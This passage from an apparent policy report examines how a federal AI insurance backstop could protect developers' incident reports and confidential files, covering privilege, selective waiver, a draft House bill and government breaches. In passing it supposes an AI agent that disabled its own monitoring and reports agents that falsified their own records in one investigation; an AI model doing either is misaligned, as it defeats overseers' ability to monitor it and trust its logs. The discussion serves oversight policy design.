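The developer could reply that its insurer is not an outsider. Courts often let a policyholder share privileged material with a liability insurer that is helping to defend a claim, because the two have a common interest. But Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that directly decided whether this applies to insurance against hacking, where sharing often happens before anyone sues. The argument would be weak in April, when the public underwriter is setting the developer's premium, but stronger after July if total losses threatened to reach the government's layer, because the developer and the underwriter would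 then both want to defeat the claims.

The plaintiff's lawyers can ask for everything the developer gave the underwriter about the incident, even without knowing that the forensic report exists. Unless the common-interest argument succeeds, the developer may have to produce the report, including its account of the January warning.

### Why most federal appeals courts reject selective waiver

The developer might still argue for selective waiver, which would let it give privileged material to the government while withholding it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this argument in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). A law firm had investigated whether Diversified bribed other companies' purchasing agents, and Diversified gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in response to a subpoena. The court feared that companies would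 stop commissioning such investigations if cooperating with the commission exposed the results to private plaintiffs.

By April 2012, ten of the thirteen federal appeals courts had rejected the selective waiver doctrine and only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it, according to the list in *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). The list omits the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits.

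Even a written confidentiality agreement may not protect material given to the government. The telephone company Qwest gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under such agreements. Shareholders then asked for the same pages, and in 2006 the Tenth Circuit refused to protect them, partly because the agreements did little to stop the government from sharing them.

The Ninth Circuit first considered selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), according to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects "Selective Waiver" of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2012). The case arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) recounts that an employee of Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the character's creators and their heirs, had sent documents to DC Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them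 the documents under a grand jury subpoena. DC Comics then successfully demanded everything he had given the prosecutors.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that privilege exists to encourage frank conversations between lawyers and clients, and that those conversations don't require selective waiver, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Selective Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2012). Selective waiver mainly encourages companies to cooperate with the government. That may be a good reason for a new privilege, but the court thought Congress should create it, and Congress had not adopted selective waiver when it passed a general rule on waiver in 2008.

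Toberoff also argued that the subpoena had forced him to disclose the documents. Involuntary disclosure doesn't waive privilege, but *Ninth Circuit rejects 'selective waiver' of attorney-client privilege* (Shimada, Bowen and Wang, 2012) points out that handing over subpoenaed documents isn't necessarily involuntary. Toberoff had asked for the investigation and hadn't contested the subpoena. A developer that disclosed records as a condition of optional cover would have an even weaker argument, because it could have declined to apply.

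In 2006, Congress provided that anyone who gives privileged information to a bank supervisor during supervision does not waive the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). This rule protects the bank's own privilege, which is separate from the bank examination privilege. It doesn't cover an AI underwriter, but a backstop statute could copy it almost word for word.

Such a clause would preserve only the privileges a developer already has. In the example, it would protect the forensic report if the report was privileged in March. It would not protect the agent's logs or an ordinary email from the engineer reporting the flaw.

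### How privilege concerns shape cyber investigations

Preserving privilege over an incident report doesn't help an underwriter if nobody writes the report. Schwarcz and colleagues studied this problem through 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 insurers' published lists of approved lawyers, along with other specialists and people interviewees recommended. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and at least two of the three researchers attended, one of whom took notes. The researchers later sent participants a summary to correct, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

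None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to record every mistake the company had made. Lawyers were more likely to want a report if the company had been well protected, so the reports that exist probably make security look better than it is.

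The lawyers also shaped the reports they did allow. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several kept recommendations out of writing, because a client that adopted three of nine suggestions could look negligent if one of the other six would have prevented the next attack. Investigators said this made it harder for a company's technical staff to remember the advice or persuade managers to pay for it.

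Insurers learned little from these investigations, even though they often paid for much of the response. They almost never received written findings. A broker described lawyers showing insurers slides but refusing to let them keep copies or take photographs. One insurer tried discussing incidents after paying the claim, when clients no longer had to fear a denial, but clients and their lawyers often still held back.

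The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are or prove that privilege law causes them. The sample favored firms that specialize in breaches and included no in-house general counsels. Some lawyers also withheld documents because an insurer might deny the claim or raise the premium, and a rule preserving privilege wouldn't remove that motive.

A public underwriter might have more bargaining power than these insurers, who worried that customers would leave if they asked for too much. A foreign insurer obtained one report by refusing to pay the claim without it. A state insurance regulator could usually get information from the companies it licensed because it could threaten their licenses. The underwriter could similarly require a written report after every serious incident, but unless the report's use in lawsuits and enforcement were limited,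 lawyers would probably make sure it contained as little as possible.

Congress has already protected some reports of cyber incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 preserved privilege for certain threat data that companies voluntarily gave the Department of Homeland Security, and a 2022 law preserves it for mandatory reports from critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and colleagues object that neither law promotes sharing with insurers or adequately protects the information in unrelated lawsuits. The 2022 law protects more than they suggest, because it keeps the report, and any record created solely to prepare it, out of discovery and evidence. But a plaintiff could still seek records from the company's investigation, which usually serves other purposes too.

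### Four protections for candid reports

Several older programs also restrict how others may use candid reports. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA receives the reports because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could punish the people who send them. Part 193 of the FAA's rules protects safety data that airlines and others give the FAA voluntarily.

A 2005 law protects "patient safety work product", such as a hospital's analysis of a medical error, prepared for a patient safety organization. A 2002 law protects "critical infrastructure information", which companies give the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids.

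| Program | Who gets protection | Protection | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, for enforcement; it usually waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days | Accidents and crimes; the FAA may still act on facts it learns independently |
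| FAA part 193 | Airlines and others that volunteer data under an approved program | The FAA generally may not release the data, even under FOIA | Criminal investigations; uncorrected dangers; facts available from other sources |
| Patient safety work product | Hospitals, doctors and other providers | No subpoena, discovery or use in evidence in most civil, criminal and disciplinary cases | Certain evidence of a crime, after a judge reviews it privately; medical records and other separate records |
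| Protected critical infrastructure information | Companies that volunteer information in good faith | No direct use in civil lawsuits without written consent; no release under FOIA or state records laws | Criminal investigations; Congress; facts that others obtain independently |

CSIS proposes housing an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like NASA, isn't primarily an enforcement agency. An underwriter would need to know which developer a report came from, but not always which engineer wrote it. A backstop could therefore withhold engineers' names from the underwriter and still use their reports to set the developer's premium.

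Part 193 leaves a large gap because it restricts disclosure by the FAA but not by the airline. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people, victims' families asked the airline for reports that its pilots had made under a voluntary program. A federal judge ordered Comair to produce them, although a federal judge in Florida had given similar American Airlines reports some protection in 1997, in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. AI developers would want a statute to settle, before an accident, whether such reports are protected in litigation.

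The medical law gives much stronger protection against plaintiffs, but that protection depends on keeping protected analysis separate from ordinary records. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the law to withhold medical-error records that state law required it to create. An AI developer could face the same dispute if it put a legally required incident report into a protected insurance file.

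The infrastructure law defines "voluntary" to exclude information that an agency relies on to grant a license or permit. A similar definition in an AI statute might leave insurance applications unprotected, because the underwriter would rely on them to grant cover. The statute should therefore protect information that developers submit as a condition of cover.

Statutes also have to address evidence that officials find with the help of a protected report. Suppose an official reads that an agent disabled its monitoring on March 1 and then demands the original logs for that day. A ban on using the report itself might allow this, whereas the aviation rule would prevent the FAA from using information derived from the report. For AI, banning derived evidence from civil penalty cases would encourage candid reporting, but it could lead to long arguments about how investigators found each record.

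### State incident reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, but the office may share them with the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies.

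New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its confidentiality provisions appear to resemble California's, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to be a similar law. An exemption from public-records disclosure, like a FOIA exemption, doesn't establish a privilege in court. It also doesn't ensure that a developer keeps its attorney-client privilege when it includes its lawyers' findings in a report.

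Short deadlines make incident reports riskier for developers because early explanations are often wrong. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who blamed a breach on the technology director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that computer. A plaintiff could present a similar mistake in an AI incident report as an admission or evidence of incompetence. A statute could keep preliminary explanations out of evidence while requiring the developer to preserve the original logs.

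A developer might also have to send different versions of the same account to California, New York, Illinois and the underwriter. If the law protected only the underwriter's copy, a plaintiff could ask for one of the others. A backstop statute could protect every copy, as the infrastructure law does when federal officials share protected information with a state.

### The draft ban on using information to regulate

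The June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives contains a use limit, a rule restricting what others may use shared information for. Under section 102(d), if a company gives information to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. Like the FOIA exemption in the same section, the rule probably doesn't cover incident reports.

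This clause restricts only governments, so it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from demanding the information or using it in court. It also doesn't preserve attorney-client privilege. The draft protects verifiers from most lawsuits over disasters they fail to prevent and delays discovery in the few it allows, but it gives developers no similar protection. Developers and verifiers must also keep unredacted audit reports and supporting materials for five years, so a plaintiff would know that the evidence should exist.

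The clause is awkward to apply to verifiers' reports. Under subsection (c), the director must refer matters arising from audits to the Attorney General for enforcement, but subsection (d) prohibits regulatory use of information that companies supply under subsection (c). A court would probably follow the more specific instruction about referrals. The clause also protects the activities of the "entity" that supplied the information, so if a verifier submitted a report, a literal reading could protect the verifier from regulation but not the developer.

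Unlike the infrastructure law, the draft has no exception for facts that a government obtains independently. A developer could give the Center its test results and then argue that no regulator could act on the same results, even if a whistleblower also supplied them. Courts might reject such a broad reading, but adding one sentence to the bill would prevent the dispute.

State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could also sue developers for violating section 111, on incident reports, or section 112, on verifiers. For example, a report might show that the developer discovered the incident 40 days earlier and so missed the 15-day deadline.

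The draft does not say that attorneys general may use these reports only to enforce the two sections, and it leaves generally applicable state laws in place. An attorney general who learned that an agent had disabled its monitoring might therefore investigate whether the developer had deceived customers about the agent's safety. This would help the public if the developer had lied, but developers would have to write their reports assuming that dozens of prosecutors might read them.

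### Whether a use limit would stop a premium increase

Section 102(d) would not apply to information the underwriter collected directly from the developer, because the developer wouldn't have given it to the Center. It is harder to say whether the section would apply if the underwriter received the Center's copy. The underwriter would be part of the federal government, so the answer would depend on whether setting a premium counts as regulating.

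Two Supreme Court cases about federal labor law suggest how a judge might rule. In 1986, the Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly violated labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. In 1993, the Court let the Massachusetts agency cleaning up Boston Harbor require contractors to follow a labor agreement, because the agency was managing its own project as a private owner would.

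A premium based on expected losses looks more like the Boston Harbor agreement. Suppose a near miss leads the underwriter to raise its estimate of the annual chance of a $40 billion government payout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The break-even premium rises from $40 million to $200 million. A private insurer would also want to charge more. If the use limit prevented the increase, taxpayers would subsidize the developer by $160 million a year because it had reported the danger.

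A safety condition is harder to classify. A requirement to monitor every coding agent resembles an ordinary insurance condition if it reduces covered losses and the developer can buy cover elsewhere or do without it. It looks much more like regulation if cover is compulsory and a developer that refuses the condition has to stop operating. A condition unrelated to covered losses would be the hardest to defend.

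Congress could avoid this uncertainty by listing the permitted uses of incident reports. The underwriter needs to use them to set premiums, require precautions, investigate claims and warn other developers about flaws. The statute could also prohibit agencies from imposing fines based solely on a timely report, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate concealment.

But a developer might hide the next near miss to avoid the $160 million increase. The underwriter could charge a smaller increase if the developer reported quickly and repaired the flaw, and a larger surcharge if it concealed the incident. Suppose reporting and repairing would raise the premium by $20 million, while the surcharge for concealment would be $160 million. Reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 12.5 percent. The underwriter would still need random inspections or whistleblowers to make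 discovery that likely.

### What victims could lose

Victims can reasonably object that limiting the use of incident records in lawsuits keeps them from using the developer's best explanation of how it harmed them. If an AI agent corrupts a business's accounts, the business may know only that its records are wrong. The developer's forensic report could identify the responsible model, the failed safeguard and the employees who knew about the failure.

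Supporters of a shield would reply that victims can't use a report that nobody writes. Suppose that without a shield, lawyers allow a written report after five of 100 serious incidents. With a shield, developers might write 80 reports, none of which plaintiffs could use. Plaintiffs would lose five reports and the underwriter would gain 75. Those five might be among the least damaging to the company, since lawyers are more willing to allow reports that make it look careful.

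The case for protecting incident records doesn't justify shielding routine safety tests. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought companies would keep testing their security before an attack even though the results were rarely privileged. If AI developers behave similarly, protecting their routine tests would take evidence from victims without producing many more tests. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose a privilege that covers only the response to an incident and isn't lost when a company shares the protected material with insurers and regulators.

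The same privilege could still hide what a developer knew before a later accident. In the example, the engineer's January warning might appear in a near-miss report that the developer sent to the underwriter. The report would be part of the response to the near miss, but it would also be important evidence that the developer knew of the danger before March 1. A statute could protect the engineer's analysis of the near miss while letting plaintiffs establish when the developer learned of the flaw and what it did next.

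American aviation law already makes a similar distinction. Plaintiffs may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a civil suit for damages, but they may use its investigators' factual reports. Both sides can hire experts to explain the facts.

In AI cases, leaving the facts discoverable may not be enough for plaintiffs. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first set of transcripts omitted most of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified some of their own records. A plaintiff could receive thousands of files and miss the few that mattered. The original model might also be unavailable, leaving the plaintiff's expert unable to reproduce the failure.

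Schwarcz and colleagues would pair the privilege they propose with a duty to disclose forensic evidence. One version would require logs and other files to be preserved automatically after a serious breach, for use by plaintiffs and regulators. Target's response to its 2013 breach shows how evidence open to plaintiffs can be kept separate from privileged work. The payment card industry required one investigation, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain material from it. A court protected a separate investigation done for Target's lawyers.

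None of the lawyers in the study ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege. They considered it too expensive and unnecessary. An AI statute could make the factual investigation compulsory and have the underwriter pay for it from premiums. It could also require the developer to preserve the model version, the agent's original logs and the relevant settings, and to give victims an index of them. A judge could allow limited use of the shielded report if a plaintiff showed that important evidence had disappeared.

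Paying for the top layer would give the underwriter its own reason to favor secrecy, because the government may owe nothing if victims can't prove that the developer is liable. A court or an independent official should therefore decide disputes about the shield.

The Price-Anderson Act reduces this conflict by requiring the nuclear industry to give up most defenses based on fault when the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims don't have to prove carelessness. A similar rule for AI would make a shielded report less important to victims, though they would still need evidence that a particular model had caused their losses. The rule would also help them only after an official declaration, and the NRC decided that even the accident at Three Mile Island didn't qualify for one.

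## Preventing leaks by people, agencies and networks

Rules about public release and lawsuits protect the developer file only from people who follow them. A thief will ignore them, and a contractor may break one without noticing by emailing a document to the wrong address. The underwriter would therefore also need to control who can open the file, where copies are kept and what its own decisions reveal.

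### Who could read the file

The table lists the likely readers of a developer file, their current access under American law, and conditions that a statute or contract could add.

| Reader | Access under current law | Condition to attach |
|---|---|---|
| The underwriter's staff | Whatever the program's statute or the insurance contract allows | Access only to the files they work on; limits on shareholdings and later jobs |
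| Technical contractors | Only what their contract allows | A promise that the developer itself can enforce; no work for its rivals |
| Private insurers and reinsurers | None without a contract or the developer's consent | One shared expert, who takes no copies; no use in pricing other policies |
| Other federal agencies | No general right, but the underwriter may usually share unless a law forbids it | A fixed list of agencies and purposes; no passing the material on |
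| Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | A broad statutory right to an agency's records | Reading at the underwriter's office where possible |
| Congress and its staff | Committees can demand records, by subpoena if necessary | Notice to the developer; closed sessions or redacted copies, if the committee agrees |

The penalties for leaking depend on who leaks. Officials can be imprisoned under the Trade Secrets Act, and federal law generally extends the same penalties to officials at a second agency that receives the information and to GAO's auditors. The act does not cover most ordinary contractors. Federal procurement rules have long required contractors that see companies' secrets while advising an agency to promise those companies that they will protect the secrets, but a contractor that breaks this promise usually risks a lawsuit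 rather than prison. A small underwriter would probably give contractors much of its technical work, so a backstop statute should extend the criminal penalty to them.

Each additional copy is another place the file can leak from. If the underwriter has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year and sends copies to a contractor, an auditor and two other agencies, each with the same independent risk, the yearly chance of at least one breach rises from 1 percent to about 4.9 percent. Letting all four read the underwriter's copy instead would avoid most of that increase, although an intruder could still steal a reader's password.

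### Congress and its staff

FOIA gives the underwriter no grounds for withholding information from a congressional committee such as the Senate Banking Committee, even if Exemption 4 lets it withhold the same information from a journalist. The act provides that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", and the NRC's rules, published on FindLaw, include the same provision.

The provision doesn't create a right to the records either. A committee's power to demand them comes from the Constitution, and the executive branch sometimes resists on other grounds, such as executive privilege. The Justice Department reads the provision as covering each chamber and its committees, which usually act through a chair. The department treats a request from an individual member much like one from anybody else.

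A developer would have little chance of getting a court to stop the underwriter from giving its information to Congress. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's estimates of its natural gas reserves, and presumed that the subcommittee would act responsibly. The Constitution also protects members of Congress who reveal information in their official work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held the next year that prosecutors couldn't question him or his aide about what they did at the hearing. A senator who read out a developer's training recipe at a hearing would have the same protection.

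Congress could still give developers some warning. The Federal Trade Commission must by statute tell a company immediately when a committee asks for information that the company designated as confidential. With similar notice, an AI developer could ask the committee to accept a summary or to send staff to read the record at the underwriter's office, though the committee could refuse.

### Three intrusions into government files

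The closest precedent for a leak from an underwriter is an intrusion into the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. From about May 2023 to February 2025, someone read the agency's email through a service account, a type of account normally used by software, with administrator privileges. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg's report on a draft letter to Congress, reported that the intrusion affected more than 100 accounts and about 150,000 emails, including some from senior deputy comptrollers' mailboxes.

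The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that Microsoft noticed unusual activity on February 11 and alerted the agency, which confirmed the intrusion the next day. On February 26 the OCC (2025) announced that it saw "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". On April 8, however, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. It sent the letter to the banks on April 14, 61 days after confirming the intrusion. S&P Global, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that many banks did not know about the intrusion until the press covered it in April.

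JPMorgan Chase and BNY then paused electronic sharing with the OCC, while Citigroup, which was under an OCC consent order, did not (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*). Banks regularly gave the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer security, so some feared that the emails could help hackers plan the next attack. A former OCC enforcement lawyer called the pause "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority".

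That description seems too strong, because the OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank records throughout. Still, the episode shows that a breach can interrupt the flow of information to an agency as well as expose its secrets. An AI underwriter should expect developers to react the same way. Its contracts could let a developer suspend electronic transfers after a breach as long as it let inspectors read the same records in person. The *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), which SIFMA, the securities industry's association, and three other trade groups sent to the Treasury, complains that some OCC examiners kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

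A similar intrusion occurred at CISA, the federal agency that advises other organizations on cybersecurity. CISA ran a program that required chemical plants at high risk of terrorism to submit their inventories, vulnerabilities and site security plans. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to January 23–26, 2024. The intruder installed software for running remote commands on an Ivanti remote-access device and used the software several times over two days.

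CISA found no evidence that any data left the system. The agency had encrypted the data, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the encryption keys. It still warned participants that someone might have seen their security plans. According to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*, CISA first officially disclosed the intrusion months after officials had acknowledged it to journalists in March.

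Congress had let the program's legal authority lapse in July 2023. CISA was still storing plants' security plans half a year after it lost the power to require them. An AI backstop could lapse in the same way, with nobody responsible for deleting the files.

The Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee in a letter on December 30, 2024 that attackers had breached its systems through a supplier. They stole a key from BeyondTrust, which provided remote technical support, and used it to reach staff computers and unclassified documents. BeyondTrust had alerted the department on December 8. The letter attributes the intrusion to a group backed by the Chinese state but doesn't give its start date.

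Unclassified files can still be sensitive, and most of an underwriter's file on an AI developer would be unclassified. CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that the attackers got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files. They also reached material from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks and collects confidential details of the companies involved. SecurityWeek relays a Washington Post report that the attackers also targeted the Treasury's sanctions office.

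In all three cases the intruders got in through accounts or equipment meant for remote administration. None of the reports on these cases identifies a company that lost money as a result. The damage may have been small, but it may also have gone unnoticed, because a company that loses a contract to a better-informed rival rarely finds out why.

Employees also leak information. In 2023, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau employee sent confidential supervisory information to a personal email account. A later inspector general's review, cited in SIFMA's letter, found that the bureau's guidance did not properly limit staff access to such information and that the bureau had no defined process for notifying companies affected by a breach.

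### The bank regulators' promises of July 2026

In July 2026 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) responded to these problems with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). It concerns "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams, detailed results of attempts to break into a bank's systems, specific weaknesses in its controls and plans for replacing its executives. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) confirms that the new approach covers community banks as well as large ones.

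A bank's managers first identify the documents they consider highly sensitive. Examiners then discuss with them whether the documents qualify and, if so, how to limit what the agency collects. Examiners can read the documents at the bank, view them on the bank's systems, or accept redacted or summarized versions. A bank that disagrees can take the matter to more senior officials. Examiners can still take a copy if they need it for the supervisory record and their superiors approve.

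The regulators also promised to notify a bank of a material breach of its confidential supervisory information within 72 hours. The FDIC (2026) describes this in a press release as 72 hours "after discovery", but under the statement itself, the period begins only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a breach has occurred and has identified the banks it affects.

That difference would have mattered in the OCC case. If the 72 hours had run from discovery, the banks would have heard by mid-February 2025. But Robertson and colleagues reported that in mid-April the OCC was still reading the emails and had not decided whether it needed to alert any particular bank. Under the statement's wording, the 72 hours might not have started by then.

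Banks also can't enforce the promise, because under its final paragraph the statement creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the agencies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026) adds that the duty to notify is subject to "applicable legal considerations", which the agencies don't define, and that the bank is responsible for identifying sensitive documents. An unenforceable promise also does little to strengthen regulators' incentives to prevent leaks. Lofchie's *Bank Regulators Set Coordinated Approach to Handling Sensitive Information Requested During Examinations* suggests that regulators may be more vulnerable than companies because they have less reason to fear lawsuits, penalties or a damaged reputation.

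The industry has mostly welcomed the statement anyway. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* praises the agencies for clarifying that banks can keep highly sensitive data on their own systems. That reading is generous, since the agencies promised only to "consider" such options.

An AI underwriter could commit to a firm deadline for reporting breaches more easily than a bank regulator could. The OCC had to search the emails of more than 100 officials to learn which of its many banks the emails mentioned. An underwriter with five developers could warn all five as soon as it suspected a breach, and tell them later whose files the intruder had opened. The insurance contract could make the deadline binding and set a fixed payment for each day of delay.

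Banks want more than the regulators have offered. In SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), nine trade associations (listed in SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*) recommend that a regulator and a bank agree in writing, before any transfer, where the regulator will store the data, who may see it, and when and how the regulator will dispose of it. They count AI models, data sources and validation records as sensitive. The same written terms would suit a developer file well.

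But the associations also argue that banks should not share the results of simulated attacks outside the company at all. An underwriter couldn't accept that, because these results are some of its best evidence of whether a developer's safeguards work, but it could agree to read them without taking copies away.

### What leaving documents with the developer saves

Suppose a developer gives the underwriter secrets that would cost the developer $5 billion if exposed, and the underwriter has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the documents that account for 80 percent of that loss stay with the developer, a breach at the underwriter would cost the developer $1 billion, and the expected loss falls to $10 million a year.

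The $40 million saving is large compared with the value of the accuracy likely to be lost. In the earlier example of a $10 billion government layer, a 90 percent accurate assessment was worth $10.5 million a year more than a 60 percent accurate one. Even if leaving the documents behind sacrificed that entire amount, the saving would be nearly four times as large. Inspectors should keep most of the accuracy if they can read the documents before leaving them. The comparison omits the fact that a less accurate premium rewards safety less.

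The 1 percent figure is invented. Three known intrusions in two years don't establish a rate, because nobody has published how many comparable collections the government holds or how many intrusions it has missed. At 5 percent, the expected losses would be $250 million and $50 million, and leaving documents behind would avoid five times as much expected loss.

The figures also leave out the developer's own risk of a breach. The documents can be stolen from its computers whether or not the government has a copy, so keeping them there only avoids creating a second target. The example covers only one developer. If five developers each entrusted $5 billion of secrets to the same system, one intrusion could expose $25 billion at once, which would attract much more determined thieves.

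The expected loss counts only what the developer would lose, and its most serious omission is harm to the public. Instructions for defeating a safeguard may have almost no commercial value. Suppose the remaining documents include 12 pages of such instructions, and that a leak would carry a 10 percent chance of an attack costing the public $20 billion. Those pages would add $20 million a year to the expected loss, twice as much as all the commercial secrets that the underwriter kept. Sorting documents by commercial value alone would have left the most dangerous ones in the government's hands. The underwriter should therefore remove material that would help an attacker before it removes material that would help a rival.

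### The other protections and their costs

Banks told SIFMA that they received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. An underwriter could collect less by making its staff name the decision that each record would inform before they request it. Its estimates would sometimes be less accurate, because a log that nobody thought relevant may turn out to matter. Missing details can also hamper the response to a breach. CISA had never collected contact details for the people whom chemical plants submitted for terrorist vetting, so after a breach it had to ask the plants to warn them.

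Inspection on the developer's premises, which the NRC already uses in its audits, suits records that the underwriter needs to read only once. It requires travel and time, and it leaves the underwriter with few records to consult if a dispute arises years later. The developer could instead host the records on a website that prevents downloading, as SIFMA recommends. But every login is a way into the developer's network, so a locked room is safer for instructions that an attacker could use.

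The underwriter could store whatever it had to keep on isolated computers, with no connection to the internet or to the underwriter's email. That would have closed the routes the intruders took at the OCC, CISA and the Treasury. But isolated computers are slow to work with, and frustrated staff find ways around them, such as retyping a passage into an ordinary email. Isolation would also cut analysts off from commercial AI tools like those the Hugging Face investigators relied on. The underwriter could run a model on its own isolated machines, but it would have to buy the hardware and might need to use a weaker model.

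Access logs record who opened which file. The Treasury credited detailed logs with helping it respond to the intrusion into its systems. Logs are less useful for catching an intruder in the act unless somebody watches them. The OCC had email logs going back to 2022, which it analyzed after Microsoft's warning, but the intruder had been reading emails for most of that time. A useful system would raise an alarm if, for example, an analyst who normally opens ten files a day opened 300 in a night. Monitoring takes staff time, and analysts who know that a supervisor will question unusual reading may stop following hunches.

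Deleting records on a set schedule limits how far back an intruder can read. If records arrive at a steady rate, an underwriter that deletes them after one year holds a fifth as many as one that deletes them after five. But a claim may arrive in the sixth year, when both would have deleted the relevant records. Federal agencies also need a schedule approved by the National Archives before they can delete records, and they must keep any that are the subject of a lawsuit or a pending FOIA request. The underwriter could return old records to the developer and keep only a hash of each, if the schedule allowed it and the developer were required to preserve the originals.

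Separate teams for rival developers would prevent an analyst who had just read one company's training method from advising another. If each developer needed four specialists, the underwriter would have to employ 20 people to cover five developers, and it could struggle to find that many. A combined team might need only eight or ten. Separate teams would also find it harder to notice that two models share a flaw, which is the kind of correlation that matters most for a backstop. One solution is a small central group that sees every team's findings about failures but none of the training methods.

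Limits on shareholding are the easiest to write. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but it exempts small holdings in listed companies. A stricter rule would ban the underwriter's staff and contractors from owning any part of a developer. It should also cover shares in the developers' large corporate investors, because Microsoft shareholders have a stake in OpenAI and Amazon shareholders have one in Anthropic. Diversified funds could be exempt. The ban would matter more once developers sold shares to the public, since an official who had read about an undisclosed accident could then trade on it.

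Leaks through later employment are harder to prevent. A former federal official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but may generally take a job with that company or its rival. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they recently examined. Congress wrote that rule to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. A similar rule for AI inspectors would not prevent someone who had read one developer's file from joining a competitor, so a backstop statute would need to restrict moves to both the inspected developer and its competitors.

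A year's wait would probably be long enough to protect most training details, because models change quickly. The underwriter could make the wait bearable by paying people during it. If five specialists left each year and each received $400,000, this would cost $2 million a year, which is small next to the $40 million saving in the example above. Recruitment would be a bigger problem, because engineers lose some of their professional value when they spend a year away from frontier work. A strict rule would also exclude many outside evaluators, who usually depend on work from several developers.

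### What outsiders could work out without a leak

With only a few insured developers, the underwriter could reveal a finding without disclosing any documents. A developer's premium can reveal its rating, as a bank's premium can, and a delay or refusal can reveal just as much.

Suppose one developer in ten has a serious unresolved safety problem. The underwriter delays renewing cover for 80 percent of these developers, and for 5 percent of the others because of missing paperwork. A journalist who learns of a delay can then infer a 64 percent chance that the developer has a serious problem, up from 10 percent. If the underwriter delayed 40 percent of the others instead of 5 percent, the journalist could infer only about an 18 percent chance, but the extra delays would inconvenience many careful companies in order to hide problems at a few.

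A better approach would be to extend every expiring policy automatically on its old terms until the underwriter decided, and to announce all decisions on the same day. Outsiders could then learn the results but not which developers had run into difficulty. The government would have to keep insuring a dangerous developer at the old price for a few more weeks. A refusal would still be obvious if the underwriter published the names of the developers it covered.

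Securities law could require developers to disclose some of this. A listed company must generally report the early termination of an important contract outside its ordinary business within four business days, and losing government cover might qualify. It must also correct statements that would otherwise mislead investors, such as a favorable claim about its insurance. If a backstop statute banned developers from disclosing their ratings, it would have to explain how they could also comply with securities law. It could let them describe the underlying safety problem to investors without mentioning the underwriter's opinion of it.

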